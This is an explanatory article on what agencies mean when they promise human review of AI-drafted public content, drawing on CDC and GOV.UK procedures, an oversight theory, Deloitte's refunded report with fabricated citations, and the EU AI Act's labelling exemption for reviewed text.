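# Human review of AI-generated government content: what the promise means and how to check it

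## How AI-generated material reaches the public from a government agency

Government agencies publish web pages, fact sheets, social media posts, maps, translations, and storm and disease warnings. Since about 2023, many have drafted some of this material with generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a typed instruction. These agencies often assure the public that a person checks the result before it is published. Human review here means that someone with the power to change or stop an item examines it. The term does not specify how thorough the examination must be. Automated decisions about individuals, such as whether someone gets a benefit, are a separate subject with its own law.

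### Why a fluent draft can be false

*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines a prompt as the question or description that a user enters. It defines hallucinations as outputs that "seem plausible but are ultimately false".

Factual errors in AI-drafted material come from the way a language model generates text. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers when the prediction is wrong. To draft a fact sheet, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow the prompt, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A likely continuation is often true because much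 of the training text is true. But "stay home for 24 hours" and "stay home for 48 hours" are equally good English, and the process itself doesn't include checking which one the agency recommends.

Agencies can reduce the problem by pasting the correct source into the prompt or connecting the model to a search tool. The errors that remain are harder to see. Suppose a page tells people with flu to stay home until they have had no fever for 24 hours without using fever-reducing medicine. In a plain-language rewrite, a model might shorten this to "stay home until your fever has been gone for 24 hours". The new version is clearer and doesn't contradict the source, but it omits the condition about medicine, so a reader who is taking pills for the fever could go back to work too early.

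Developers train many image generators differently, by adding random noise to pictures and training the model to remove it. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, moving toward an image that fits the description. A map made this way has borders and lettering because the maps in the training data have them. The software does not check an atlas, and the National Weather Service has published an AI-made forecast map with towns that do not exist.

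A model's wrong sentences read just like its right ones, whereas a careless human draft often looks careless. In *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warns state and local health departments that models can "confidently produce incorrect or fabricated content". Defense Department and NASA officials told GAO that users can develop a false sense of certainty.

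### The route of one fact sheet

CDC's parent department has described some of CDC's drafting tools, and the British government publishes the instructions for Whitehall Publisher, software its departments use to put pages on GOV.UK, the central government website. Together, these sources show roughly how a flu fact sheet could reach the public, though any given agency's process may differ.

The process starts when a program office asks for a plain-language version of an existing flu page. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes a tool for this job in *Sidekick Comms bot Offering User-friendly Tips (SCOUT)*, an entry in its public list of AI uses. A CDC center was having the tool developed to rewrite web pages for lay readers and write social media posts. A communications officer picks the source page and types the prompt. At this point a person has looked at the request,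 and should also have looked at the source, because the draft will repeat any mistakes in an outdated page.

The AI produces the draft in seconds without human involvement. The officer may then compare it line by line with the source, only skim it for tone, or do something in between. CDC staff also have a chatbot that suggests edits. HHS's *ChatCDC* describes the user reviewing the suggestions and then pasting or typing them into the document, but pasting is just as easy for a user who hasn't read them closely.

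A colleague may then review the draft. On GOV.UK, the author leaves an internal note on who asked for the change and why, and selects "Submit for 2nd eyes". According to *Send standard content types for review*, the software doesn't notify anyone automatically, but the author can send a link to an editor, who publishes the draft or rejects it. The checks in *Review standard content types* include whether the title is under 65 characters and whether the summary is in plain English. Under the Welsh Government's 2019 guidance for GOV.WALES, peer reviewers look at spelling, tone, structure and style but "do not need to consider factual accuracy", because fact checking is a separate, later step. Two people may therefore have worked on the flu sheet without restoring the missing words about medicine. Somebody who knows the flu guidance has to compare the new version with the original. CDC does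 send its research, data and recommendations through a separate agency review, but it is unclear from the HHS entry whether a rewrite of a published page goes through that review again.

Sign-off is the recorded act of approving an item for release. The editor signs off on the fact sheet by pressing "Publish". The record shows that the editor approved the fact sheet, but it does not show whether the editor read it or gave it a real review first.

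Whitehall Publisher also lets an author publish without a second reader if a document is urgent and no editor is available. The author "force publishes" the document and gives a reason. *Publish standard content types* reserves this for rare circumstances. The software flags the page as "not reviewed", and an editor should look at it as soon as possible and then clear the flag.

If an editor reviews a page the morning after it is published, everyone who read it overnight saw the unreviewed version. Review before publication requires a person to complete the review before anyone outside the agency receives the item. A later audit usually examines a sample of published items or the records of their approval. It can lead to corrections and better practice, but the items it examines are already public.

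New content on GOV.UK goes live straight away, and subscribers may get an email about it. Suppose a doctor writes in about the missing words and the agency corrects the page. Under *Write change notes*, an editor adds a public note when an update gives users something new to know or do, or removes misleading guidance. A typo fix doesn't need a note. If the editor decides the correction is "minor" and writes no note, subscribers get no email, and people who followed the first version will learn of the change only if they return to the page.

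### An error under an official name

The same missing words would matter less on a private health blog, because a reader, journalist or doctor who doubts the blog can check it against the agency's page. When the mistake is on the agency's page, the source they would usually check is wrong.

TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* reports a survey of 2,205 US adults by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation. About 50% trusted CDC's advice, down from 75% in 2022, while 66% trusted state health officials and 70% trusted local ones. Many people may therefore still act on a wrong instruction from CDC, and a visible error gives those who don't trust the agency another reason to doubt it.

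AI tools also draw on official pages. Under Government Communications' *Generative AI policy*, which sets rules for UK government communicators, campaign websites allow access to the crawlers that gather text for AI search tools, so that official information appears in the tools' summaries. In the United States, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that draws on about 29,000 government websites, in September 2026. For CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, a reporter asked the chatbot how it chooses between conflicting pages. Its answer ranked the agency that runs the program first and the most recent official source second. Under such a rule, a new page with an error can displace an older page that was correct.

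### What different kinds of content ask of a reviewer

Prose with factual claims, like the flu sheet, needs to be compared with its sources. The reviewer splits the text into separate claims, finds the source for each, and then checks the sources for anything the draft left out. CDC also tells health departments to confirm that citations are valid, since a model can cite a paper that doesn't exist.

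The reviewer has to check every label, number and boundary in graphics and maps against the underlying data. Spellcheckers do not normally read lettering inside a picture. A realistic image can also show an event that never took place, even if it contains no false statement.

According to the CDC, local health departments increasingly use generative AI to draft multilingual outreach messages, plain-language advisories, and social media posts about heat and respiratory illness. These drafts then go through the departments' usual communication and leadership review. Translations need a reviewer who reads both languages and understands the subject, because an editor who reads only English can approve only the English text.

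Urgent warnings have to be right about the place, the time and the action to take, but they become less useful by the hour, so a slow review can also do harm. CDC scientists submitted a proposed alert on measles in September 2026 and heard nothing from administrators for more than a month, AP reported. CDC's director, Erica Schwartz, told AP that the office that clears direct releases was short of staff, and that a warning about measles in newborns had gone to an outside medical journal because that was quicker. Other alerts that year, including one on hantavirus, came out fairly fast. AI played no part in the reported delay, but an alert drafted faster with AI would have had to wait for the same clearance. Some of the judgment also comes before drafting. Deena Disraelly, an HHS preparedness official quoted in MeriTalk's *Health Officials*, said that the decision whether to wake state and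 local officials in the middle of the night still rests mainly on people with training and experience.

Staff cannot review live chatbot answers before publication, in the sense defined above, because the software writes each answer after the question arrives and sends it at once. They can test the chatbot before launch, read its logs afterwards, and correct the pages it draws on.

### How much agencies use these tools

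At 11 federal agencies, GAO counted 32 uses of generative AI in 2023 and 282 in 2024, while AI uses of every kind rose from 571 to 1,110. More than half of the 282 were still planned or in development. Agencies filed 61% of the 282 under internal support and 15% under government services, the heading that covers communications. That 15% is not the share that touches the public. HHS, for example, filed the SCOUT tool, which is meant to write for lay readers, under internal support. The department answered "N/A" to the form's question about whether the tool disseminates information to the public, perhaps because the tool was not yet in use.

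The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that collects the agencies' lists, published the consolidated inventory for 2025 in April 2026, with 3,611 entries. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports growth of 105% over 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%. The rates differ because they are based on different 2024 totals. Government Executive uses 1,757, and the 69% rate is consistent with the 2,133 given in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*.

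Neither rate measures new activity very well. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA went from 18 entries to 425, a jump a spokeswoman attributed to changes in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research uses. The entries also leave out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Brookings found that, among uses for which agencies gave a stage, nearly 60% were at the pilot stage or earlier.

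The inventory is weakest on what may be the most ordinary case, a press officer using a general-purpose chatbot. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the large agencies reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, FedScoop reported. Some agencies now list such commercial products separately. The HHS list includes a service named "xAI gov" for writing first drafts of documents and other communications, and for scheduling and managing social media posts, according to FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'*. CDC estimates that its internal tool saves more than 41,000 staff hours a year, mainly in content creation and coding, but the analysis behind that figure is unpublished. CDC also cites a national survey in which drafting communications was the most common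 use among local health departments that were adopting AI. These figures count tools, staff or hours rather than published items, and one inventory entry could cover a single fact sheet or a year of posts.

The best official source for the United Kingdom is the Government Communications policy on generative AI, last updated on August 1, 2025. It covers all government communicators and requires them to hold their suppliers to the same terms. Communicators may use generative AI for first drafts, plain English summaries, subtitles and translations, infographics made from official statistics, synthetic narration, sign language interpretation by digital avatars, and regional versions of campaign videos. They may not use it to deliver communications to the public "without human oversight". For static content such as press releases, posters and direct mail, oversight takes place during production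 and review and involves the communicators who create the content and the lead responsible for the activity. For chatbots and for advertising that software assembles as it runs, oversight takes place before launch, during configuration, testing and evaluation, and the technical team takes part.

The policy does not generally require communicators to label AI-made content. They must disclose when people are dealing with an AI service instead of a human, and must get written consent before replicating anyone's likeness. They will declare other uses "when doing so supports the key messages of a campaign". A leaflet's reader may therefore have no way to know that a model drafted it, and depends on the oversight it received.

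### Why agencies offer review as the main assurance

An agency could offer other assurances, such as test results for the model or a published count of errors, but human review has the practical advantage that most of it already existed. The GOV.UK steps apply to standard content however it was drafted, and CDC says it placed its AI governance inside existing IT, data and scientific review instead of building a parallel system.

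Defense Department officials told GAO that it remains unclear how generative systems arrive at certain outputs, and over half of the agencies in GAO's review mainly buy their generative AI products instead of developing them. An office in that position can promise that somebody will look at the text, even though it cannot promise much about how the text was produced.

Review also makes it possible to identify who answers for the result. Editorial responsibility means a named person or body answers for the decision to publish and for what was published, which software cannot do. Under one of CDC's principles for its own staff, a person should be accountable for the final product.

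Public opinion is another reason to promise human review. *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*, from the American health policy organization KFF, cites polling in which more adults were willing to accept AI in health care if a person would make the final check. Health care differs from leaflets and social media posts, but a communications office can see the appeal. The promise is also short enough to go at the foot of a web page. CDC says in one sentence that its experts review such material "in every case".

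## What the words "a human reviewing it" commit an agency to

CDC's full statement on its use of generative AI is four sentences long and undated. CDC says it "sometimes" uses the technology to help create content for the public, which may include web content, social media, fact sheets and graphics. "In every case, our experts review our communication materials" before use, CDC promises, "in an effort to ensure accuracy and quality". It adds that its research, data and recommendations rest on the best science currently available and go through a "separate agency review process" before release.

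### CDC's promise, phrase by phrase

The firmest words, "in every case", rule out checking only a sample. A single AI-assisted post that no expert had reviewed would make the sentence false. But the wording doesn't define a case. CDC might review each post separately, or 20 posts together as one campaign. "Communication materials" may or may not include the Spanish version, or the image descriptions that software reads aloud to blind readers.

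The public can infer from "our experts" that the reviewers work for CDC and know something relevant. That description fits an epidemiologist, but it also fits an expert in plain-language editing who knows little about flu. It may also fit the officer who wrote the prompt.

CDC names accuracy as the aim of the review when it says "in an effort to ensure accuracy and quality," so an expert who checked only tone, length and spelling would not be doing what CDC describes. The phrase is also partly an escape clause, because CDC can keep this promise and still publish a mistake.

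"Before use" means the review happens before publication. The phrase still allows changes between the two, for example if someone asks the chatbot to shorten a fact sheet after the expert has read it.

The last sentence is easy to misread. A flu fact sheet is a communication material, but it also recommends how long to stay home. Someone who reads the two sentences together may conclude that the scientists who cleared the recommendation also cleared the wording on the page, which CDC doesn't claim.

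CDC also doesn't say whether the expert can reject an item or who is responsible for a mistake. HHS repeats the promise in its inventory entries for CDC's editing chatbot and for SCOUT, the tool for rewriting web pages, but adds little about how the review works. For SCOUT, HHS answered "N/A" when asked how it complied with guidelines under the Information Quality Act, a US law on the quality of information that federal agencies give the public. When asked whether staff elsewhere in the agency could review information on the tool, including performance metrics, it answered that no documentation was available. SCOUT was still in development, so CDC may have written procedures since. Another version of the HHS entry for SCOUT lists the expected benefit as less work in creating web pages, but a thorough review would add some of that work back.

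### Six questions for any such promise

Another agency's promise will have different gaps. Six questions help to find them.

1. Who reviews the item? The reviewer has to know the subject well enough to notice a wrong claim and the language well enough to read it. It also matters whether the reviewer wrote the prompt, because people tend to see in their own drafts what they meant to say.
2. What does the reviewer look at? It could be every item or one in twenty, and the text alone or the text with its map, caption and translation.
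3. When does the review happen? It has to come before release and after the last change the AI made. If an officer has a chatbot cut an approved post to fit a character limit, the version that goes out is one that nobody has reviewed.
4. What does the reviewer compare the item with? A read-through can show that the text makes sense. Only a comparison with the sources can show that the flu sheet has lost its condition about fever medicine.
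5. What can the reviewer do about a problem? A reviewer with real power can correct the item, delay it or refuse it. Someone who first sees a press release while the minister is already reading it out can do none of these.
6. Who answers for the result? Pearce (2025), in *Use of generative AI in government*, an article for an Australian law firm, writes that agencies are ultimately responsible for the information they publish even when an AI tool helped to produce it. Most providers of public chatbots exclude liability for what their tools generate, so an agency is unlikely to recover much from them. That leaves the question of which person or office inside the agency has to explain and correct an error. EU law also pairs human review with editorial responsibility.

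### How the questions compare with a theory of oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person who supervises an AI system reduces the risk from it only if that person meets four conditions. They draw on law, philosophy, psychology and computer science.

The person must have causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that by default ignores what the person does. A reviewer who sends comments to a mailbox that nobody opens until after publication has only a pseudo-option. The person also needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would avert it. This knowledge need not be perfect. Someone reviewing the flu sheet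 needs the current flu guidance but doesn't need to know how language models work.

The third condition, self-control, means that the person can decide on any course of action open to them and follow through. This includes being able to pay attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job that could be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Finally, the person must have fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests proper weight.

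Most of the six questions bear on one of these conditions. The power to change, delay or refuse is causal power. Timing also affects causal power, because someone who reviews a page after release can no longer protect its first readers. Competence and comparison with sources contribute to epistemic access. Independence from the drafter bears mainly on intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who has to invite only the best candidates and also watch an AI tool for unfairness, though correcting the unfairness may mean inviting candidates who look weaker on paper. A press officer who must review ten posts and also get them out by noon has a similar conflict.

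The six questions barely cover self-control. A subject expert with the sources open and full authority to refuse could satisfy all six and still approve the two hundredth post of the day without checking it properly. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion and time pressure among the things that undermine oversight, so anyone who asks who the reviewer is should also ask about that person's workload. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) compares the four conditions with its own advice on designing oversight jobs, which includes making the task stimulating and giving the reviewer autonomy. A satisfying job may also make fitting intentions more likely, though it can't stop a reviewer who has a conflicting interest.

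Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition. They argue that a competent person is more likely to gain the knowledge and keep the self-control that the definition already requires. Outsiders still have reason to ask about competence separately, because a job title or a language qualification is much easier to confirm than what a reviewer knew when checking a particular fact sheet.

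The theory's four conditions don't fully cover an agency's promise, because they describe a reviewer and the promise applies to a stream of published items. A reviewer could meet all four while seeing only one post in ten. Sterz and colleagues were also writing about high-risk AI systems, and producing most fact sheets is not a high-risk use of AI. Their argument rests on concepts and earlier research, without a new experiment. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't try to settle how much is enough in a given setting.

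On their account, a person is morally responsible for something only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to it. So if the person named on the sign-off couldn't read the item or couldn't refuse it, most of the moral responsibility stays with whoever designed the process. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and perceived a weaker causal link to a drone crash, than participants who had one. This finding is about how people felt in a situation very different from approving a fact sheet, but an approver who can only say yes may well feel equally detached.

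Holding reviewers accountable can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report whenever they override the system may let a bad output stand if they expect to have trouble explaining the override. An agency creates this incentive if it requires written reasons for rejecting an AI draft but not for approving one.

### A weak, a middle and a strong reading

A promise of human review can mean very different amounts of work. The table sets out three readings.

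| Question | Weak reading | Middle reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Any employee who may approve items | Someone who knows the subject and reads the language, possibly the drafter | A qualified person who did not write the prompt |
| What? | Each item, at least at a glance | The whole item, with its images and translations | The whole item, with its images and translations |
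| When? | Before release | Before release, in the final version | Before release, in the final version, with enough time for the job |
| Against what? | The reviewer's general sense of what looks right | The sources, for every claim a reader might act on | The sources, for every claim, figure, label and citation |
| With what power? | To approve or not | To correct or delay | To refuse, even against a deadline |
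| Who answers? | The agency in general | The office that issued the item | A named person, with a review log to show who checked which version |

Some people inside government communications ask for something close to the strong reading. JGPR, a public relations firm, offers public agencies a model statement of principles by John Guilfoil. An agency that adopts it promises to verify all claims, statistics and facts from a language model, and never to post the model's output without human review, editing, fact-checking and approval. Human employees must be the "last eyes" on the content, and the human user takes responsibility for every error. Guilfoil does not ask for a second person, so a drafter could review their own work under these rules.

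### Which reading the public may assume

There is a good case for the weak reading, which is roughly what "review" means in many offices. The checks on GOV.UK include the length of the title, and peer reviewers on GOV.WALES leave fact-checking to someone else. Before 2023, readers of health leaflets had no promise that an official had traced each sentence to its source, and it isn't obvious why a new drafting tool should entitle them to one. CDC also chose its words with care, and a reader who skips over "in an effort" reads more into the sentence than CDC wrote.

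Thorough review also takes time. A post about a clinic's opening hours needs less scrutiny than a dosing chart, and Sterz and colleagues accept that different settings call for different levels of knowledge and power. If the public held every agency to a demanding standard, some agencies would send urgent messages late, and others might stop mentioning that they use AI.

These arguments count against assuming the strong reading in general. Wording like CDC's includes no promise of a second reviewer or a named official, and readers shouldn't assume one. But the arguments don't support the weak reading either. An agency mentions human review alongside AI to reassure people who have heard that AI makes things up. A glance at the draft can't justify that reassurance, because a model's false sentences look as good as its true ones. Somebody has to compare the draft with something else. The middle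 reading is the least that would justify the reassurance, so an ordinary reader may reasonably assume it.

CDC's own advice supports this. In its guide for health departments, which includes principles adapted from its internal guidance, CDC advises reviewing AI output for accuracy, completeness, and hallucinations or misleading content. Its warning signs for a department considering the technology include a lack of capacity for human review, which would be unlikely if a glance were enough, and a timeline too short for subject experts to review the output.

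The middle reading doesn't require equal effort for every post, either. The post about opening hours contains perhaps three facts, and comparing them with the clinic's schedule takes a minute. An agency that does less than this can honestly say, "A staff member reads each post before we publish it." It is fair to expect the agency to be precise, because it knows its process and chooses the words, while the public sees neither the draft nor the reviewer.

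Some agencies may drop their notices if readers come to expect more of them, and this objection is harder to answer. The public would lose a useful signal that AI was involved, but it would not lose much assurance about accuracy if the agency had only ever meant that someone glanced at the text.

### Four awkward arrangements

Suppose an editor who cannot read Spanish approves a flu sheet that a model has translated into Spanish. This satisfies the weak reading, since an employee looked at the sheet and could have stopped it. It does not satisfy the middle reading, because the editor could not tell whether the translation was accurate. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the editor has causal power without epistemic access.

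The editor might ask another model to translate the Spanish back into English and read the result. This would catch some errors, such as a missing paragraph, but it could hide others. Suppose the first model left the English word "once" in a Spanish instruction to take a medicine once a day. In Spanish, "once" means eleven. The second model may well translate the instruction as "once a day", and the editor would then miss the error.

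A health department might use a template for heat advisories, with blanks for the county, the temperature and the date. An expert approves the template in May, and software fills in the blanks and posts the results all summer. The expert has reviewed the wording, but nobody looks at the completed messages before they go out, so this arrangement fails even the weak reading. It may still be the best way to send a heat warning at three in the morning, provided the department has tested the software and the data behind it. The department should then promise to approve the wording in advance and test the system. If a model also writes free text into the blanks, the expert has approved only the text around it.

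The department could add a tool that sends unusual messages, such as one with a temperature of 140 degrees, to a person. Sterz and colleagues think this kind of preselection can help because the person has fewer items to understand. The other messages would still go out without human review, so the department couldn't promise review "in every case".

It is probably more common for prompt writers to approve their own drafts. The HHS entry for CDC's chatbot describes the user pasting or typing in the suggested edits "based upon the users review" and mentions no one else. The middle reading allows this if the user knows the subject and goes back to the source. This has some merit, because the person who chose the source page knows what the draft should contain and probably has the page open.

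But this person usually reads the AI's version first. Sterz and colleagues discuss anchoring, in which people who have seen a system's output pay more attention to information that agrees with it. One remedy they mention is to show people the output only after they have made up their own minds. Before typing the prompt, a communications officer could similarly list the facts the flu sheet must contain. The list would include "without fever-reducing medicine", which would make its absence from the draft much easier to notice. Making the list takes a few minutes and so reduces the time saved by using AI, which may be why people skip it.

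In the last arrangement, a second AI compares the draft with its source and shows a green tick, and an employee clicks "approve". If the employee doesn't read the draft, no human has reviewed it in any useful sense, and at most the weak reading holds. The employee knows only that one model's draft passed another model's check, and both models may make the same mistake. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong, makes the employee even less likely to hesitate before approving. The same software could support a real review if it showed each claim next to its source passage and the employee read both.

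### The report that Deloitte partly refunded

Australian documents show what happened to one text that several people had looked at. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the computer system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of rules for benefit recipients who must meet conditions such as looking for work. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

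Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter dated September 2, 2025, which Australia's Department of Finance (2025) later released. With the employment department's consent, the team had used a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code. Just before delivering its work, the team also used AI for two jobs it described as publishing tasks. It had the AI shorten an existing summary of a court case. It also gave the AI its complete source list and the draft citations, and told it to complete them according to a style guide.

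Neither job sounds risky, and the AI had material to work from in both cases. But the final report, dated July 4, 2025, cited books and articles that do not exist. It also quoted a federal judge and attributed the quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

People had reviewed the material. Deloitte wrote that the AI output "was subject to review", and that the review corrected some errors but missed others. The firm had trained the team on the importance of reviewing all outputs against source materials. The client also looked at the footnotes. Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released under freedom of information law include one from July 1, three days before delivery, that lists 12 "formatting issues", nine about broken links and three about page numbers. The department may have made other checks, but testing for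 broken links cannot find an invented book cited without a link.

On August 22 a journalist passed on a welfare academic's concerns to the department, which then went through the citations one by one, marking each as accurate or in need of review. Six footnotes cited a supposed 2021 book on Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, and beside two of them the department's checker wrote that the book "does not exist". The department had looked at largely the same footnotes in July, but this time it checked them against outside sources.

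Even that comparison may not be enough, because a real source may not support the sentence that cites it. The journalist also wrote that Deloitte had cited an article by the legal scholar Terry Carney, under the wrong title, in support of a modular computer system, when the article argued against a related idea. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic in nature" and defended its use of his work. A reviewer would have to read the article to judge who was right.

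On Deloitte's account, the weak reading was true of this report, but the middle reading was false, at least for the citations. In a September letter, the firm said that the review had followed its training and policies. On October 14 its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote to the department to apologise and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The firm may have learned more in the six weeks between the letters. If it did not, the two letters are compatible only if "review" meant less in the first than in the second.

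The department was also at a disadvantage because it didn't know that Deloitte had used AI on the footnotes. In a letter of September 8, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) published in another release, deputy secretary Tania Rishniw complained that Deloitte had never told the department that AI caused the errors, and said the firm had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. She asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the contract, and it did. In December officials told senators that the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

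A government that promises review "in every case" therefore has to find out when its contractors use AI and decide whose review counts. When the errors came to light, the department asked Deloitte for a personal assurance that the firm would verify the corrected report before handing it over. That was a reasonable request, but a contractor's check doesn't satisfy a promise that "our experts" review what the agency publishes. If the department had made that promise, someone on its staff would have had to look up at least the sources the findings depended on.

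Deloitte had its chief risk officer lead a new review, which corrected the citations and the summary of the court case. The firm maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. Region reported that the new version, which removed more than a dozen of the earlier errors, went online on October 3 as much of the country headed into a long weekend. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced that version on February 3, 2026, to make further corrections, according to its web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

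## Rules that make human review a legal condition

No law required CDC to promise that it would review AI-assisted material "in every case". Under European Union rules in effect since August 2, 2026, a publisher's duty to label a text as AI-made can depend on whether a person reviewed it. American rules on review are narrower, and the most demanding one covers machine translations of health information.

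### The EU label and the exemption for reviewed text

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose the use of AI in text that AI has generated or manipulated and that is "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The duty does not apply if the text has had "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, reproduces the article's fourth paragraph in full.

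The exemption applies only if someone has reviewed the text and someone is responsible for it. A health ministry that takes responsibility for everything on its website must still label an AI-drafted page that nobody checked. Bontcheva and colleagues define the text that needs a label as text with neither review nor a responsible person. Read literally, their definition leaves out the ministry's unchecked page. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat both conditions as necessary for the exemption, which fits the Act's wording better.

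The exemption for human-reviewed content covers only text. Article 50(4) also requires deployers to label deep fakes, even if a person has reviewed them. The Act defines deep fakes as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. For example, if a civil protection agency illustrates a reviewed flood warning with a realistic AI picture of a real town under water, it must label the picture but not the text.

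There is also an exemption for law enforcement. The Commission gives the example of an AI-generated police warning about a terrorist threat, posted on social media without human review. If the law authorises that use of AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, the police don't have to label the warning.

### How the rule applies to public authorities

The Act expressly defines deployers to include public authorities and agencies that use an AI system under their authority. The Commission explains "authority" as responsibility for deciding to use the system and for how it is used. When a communications officer types a prompt on an agency's behalf, the deployer is the agency, not the officer.

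Most of what agencies publish also concerns a matter of public interest. The Commission's list of such matters includes public health, public security, environmental protection, and public administration and services. One of its examples is a storm warning on a meteorological institute's social media profile, which needs a label unless someone has reviewed it. The text must be available to a fairly large and indeterminate number of readers, so the rule doesn't cover a letter to one benefit claimant or a notice on the staff intranet. It also excludes short posts that convey no real knowledge, opinion or fact.

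An agency remains the deployer when a contractor runs the AI system on its behalf and under its control. But a company that commissions an advertisement, and has no say in whether or how the advertising firm uses AI, is not a deployer. Nor is a body that only passes on AI content made by others. If a European ministry had commissioned a report like Deloitte's and posted it without knowing that the contractor had used AI for the footnotes, it might well have had no duty under Article 50(4), even though readers would have taken the report as official. An agency that asks its contractors nothing about AI may therefore have fewer duties than one that supervises them closely.

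The rule can apply to agencies outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will use the output. The Commission counts posting a deep fake on the open internet as authorising its distribution in the EU, but it excludes content that arrives there through unforeseeable channels outside the deployer's control. It isn't clear whether an American flu page would meet this test, and even if it did, a European regulator would find it very hard to enforce the rule against CDC.

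Agencies in the EU have no further grace period for labelling text. The European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* mentions a transition until December 2, 2026 for AI systems already on the market. The Guidelines limit this transition to the machine-readable marks that providers must build into their systems, though a hurried reader of the web page could think it also covers labels. If a ministry drafted a page with AI in June, the page needed a label or a real review if it was published in September, but not if it was published in July.

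Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, a national regulator that enforces these duties. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The limit for the EU's own institutions is €750,000. Article 99(8) of the Act lets each member state decide how far regulators can fine its public bodies, so a ministry may risk a large fine or none, depending on the country.

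### What counts as review

The Commission adopted its final Guidelines on July 20, 2026, less than two weeks before the duty began. Any commentary from before that date describes the draft released for comment in May, not the final test. The Guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But they are written to help the regulators who will enforce the Act, so an agency that ignores them takes a risk.

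Section 6.2.3 sets out two ways to meet the first condition. One is human review, defined as "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement on the subject. They must at least check the facts. The other is editorial control, which means that a responsible editor actually controls the content and has the authority to approve, change or reject its substance. The editor must decide on substantive grounds, such as whether the facts are right and the sources trustworthy.

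The European Commission then lists what cannot qualify:

- superficial or purely formal checks, such as correcting spelling or grammar
- the mere existence of an editorial policy
- automated review
- quick editorial approval "without substantive engagement"

A quick approval doesn't meet the legal condition because the approver hasn't examined the substance. The flu sheet discussed earlier would need a label if an editor had checked only its title length and commas.

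The same goes when a second AI checks the draft and an employee clicks "approve". The Commission gives a similar example, in which another AI system reviews and edits articles and a human editor only checks the grammar superficially. It accepts an AI-supported translation if a human has reviewed the translation itself, so approval by an editor who can't read the translation shouldn't count.

One of the Commission's examples of text that does qualify describes AI-generated public safety warnings "approved by a public official" before they go out, with the civil protection agency taking responsibility. The official must engage with the warning's content, because the list of failures rules out approval without it. A busy agency that reads only the example could conclude that a sign-off is enough. For a storm warning, an experienced official might need only a few minutes to compare the text with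 the forecaster's data.

The test is closest to the middle of the three readings of a review promise. It requires subject knowledge and attention to facts but not a second person, so an expert who wrote the prompt could review the draft. It is vaguer than that reading about what the reviewer compares the text with, so an expert could claim to have checked the flu sheet from memory.

The test also requires an editor who exercises control to be able to reject the text, but the definition of human review doesn't mention any such ability. In principle, an agency could publish a draft unchanged over an expert reviewer's objections and still say that the text had undergone human review. A regulator might not accept that, but the Commission could have closed the gap by requiring the agency to resolve the reviewer's objections. The Guidelines also don't specify how much time a reviewer needs.

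#### Changes after sign-off

The Commission says that if someone uses AI to modify, supplement or reformulate content after editorial sign-off, the deployer must treat the result as AI-generated. Any "substantive AI intervention" after the review voids the exemption.

If a press officer has a chatbot shorten an approved post, the short version needs a label, even if every word of the long one was correct. The agency can presumably regain the exemption if somebody with the right knowledge reviews the short version, which would take less time than the first review. The Commission doesn't define "substantive". Removing a double space surely isn't substantive, but replacing "should" with "must" could change the advice. The simplest approach is to schedule the review after the last AI step.

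The rule covers only changes made with AI. A press officer who shortens the post by hand could remove an important warning without voiding the exemption, but the error would harm readers just as much. An agency that cares about accuracy should therefore also have someone review late human edits.

#### Who holds editorial responsibility

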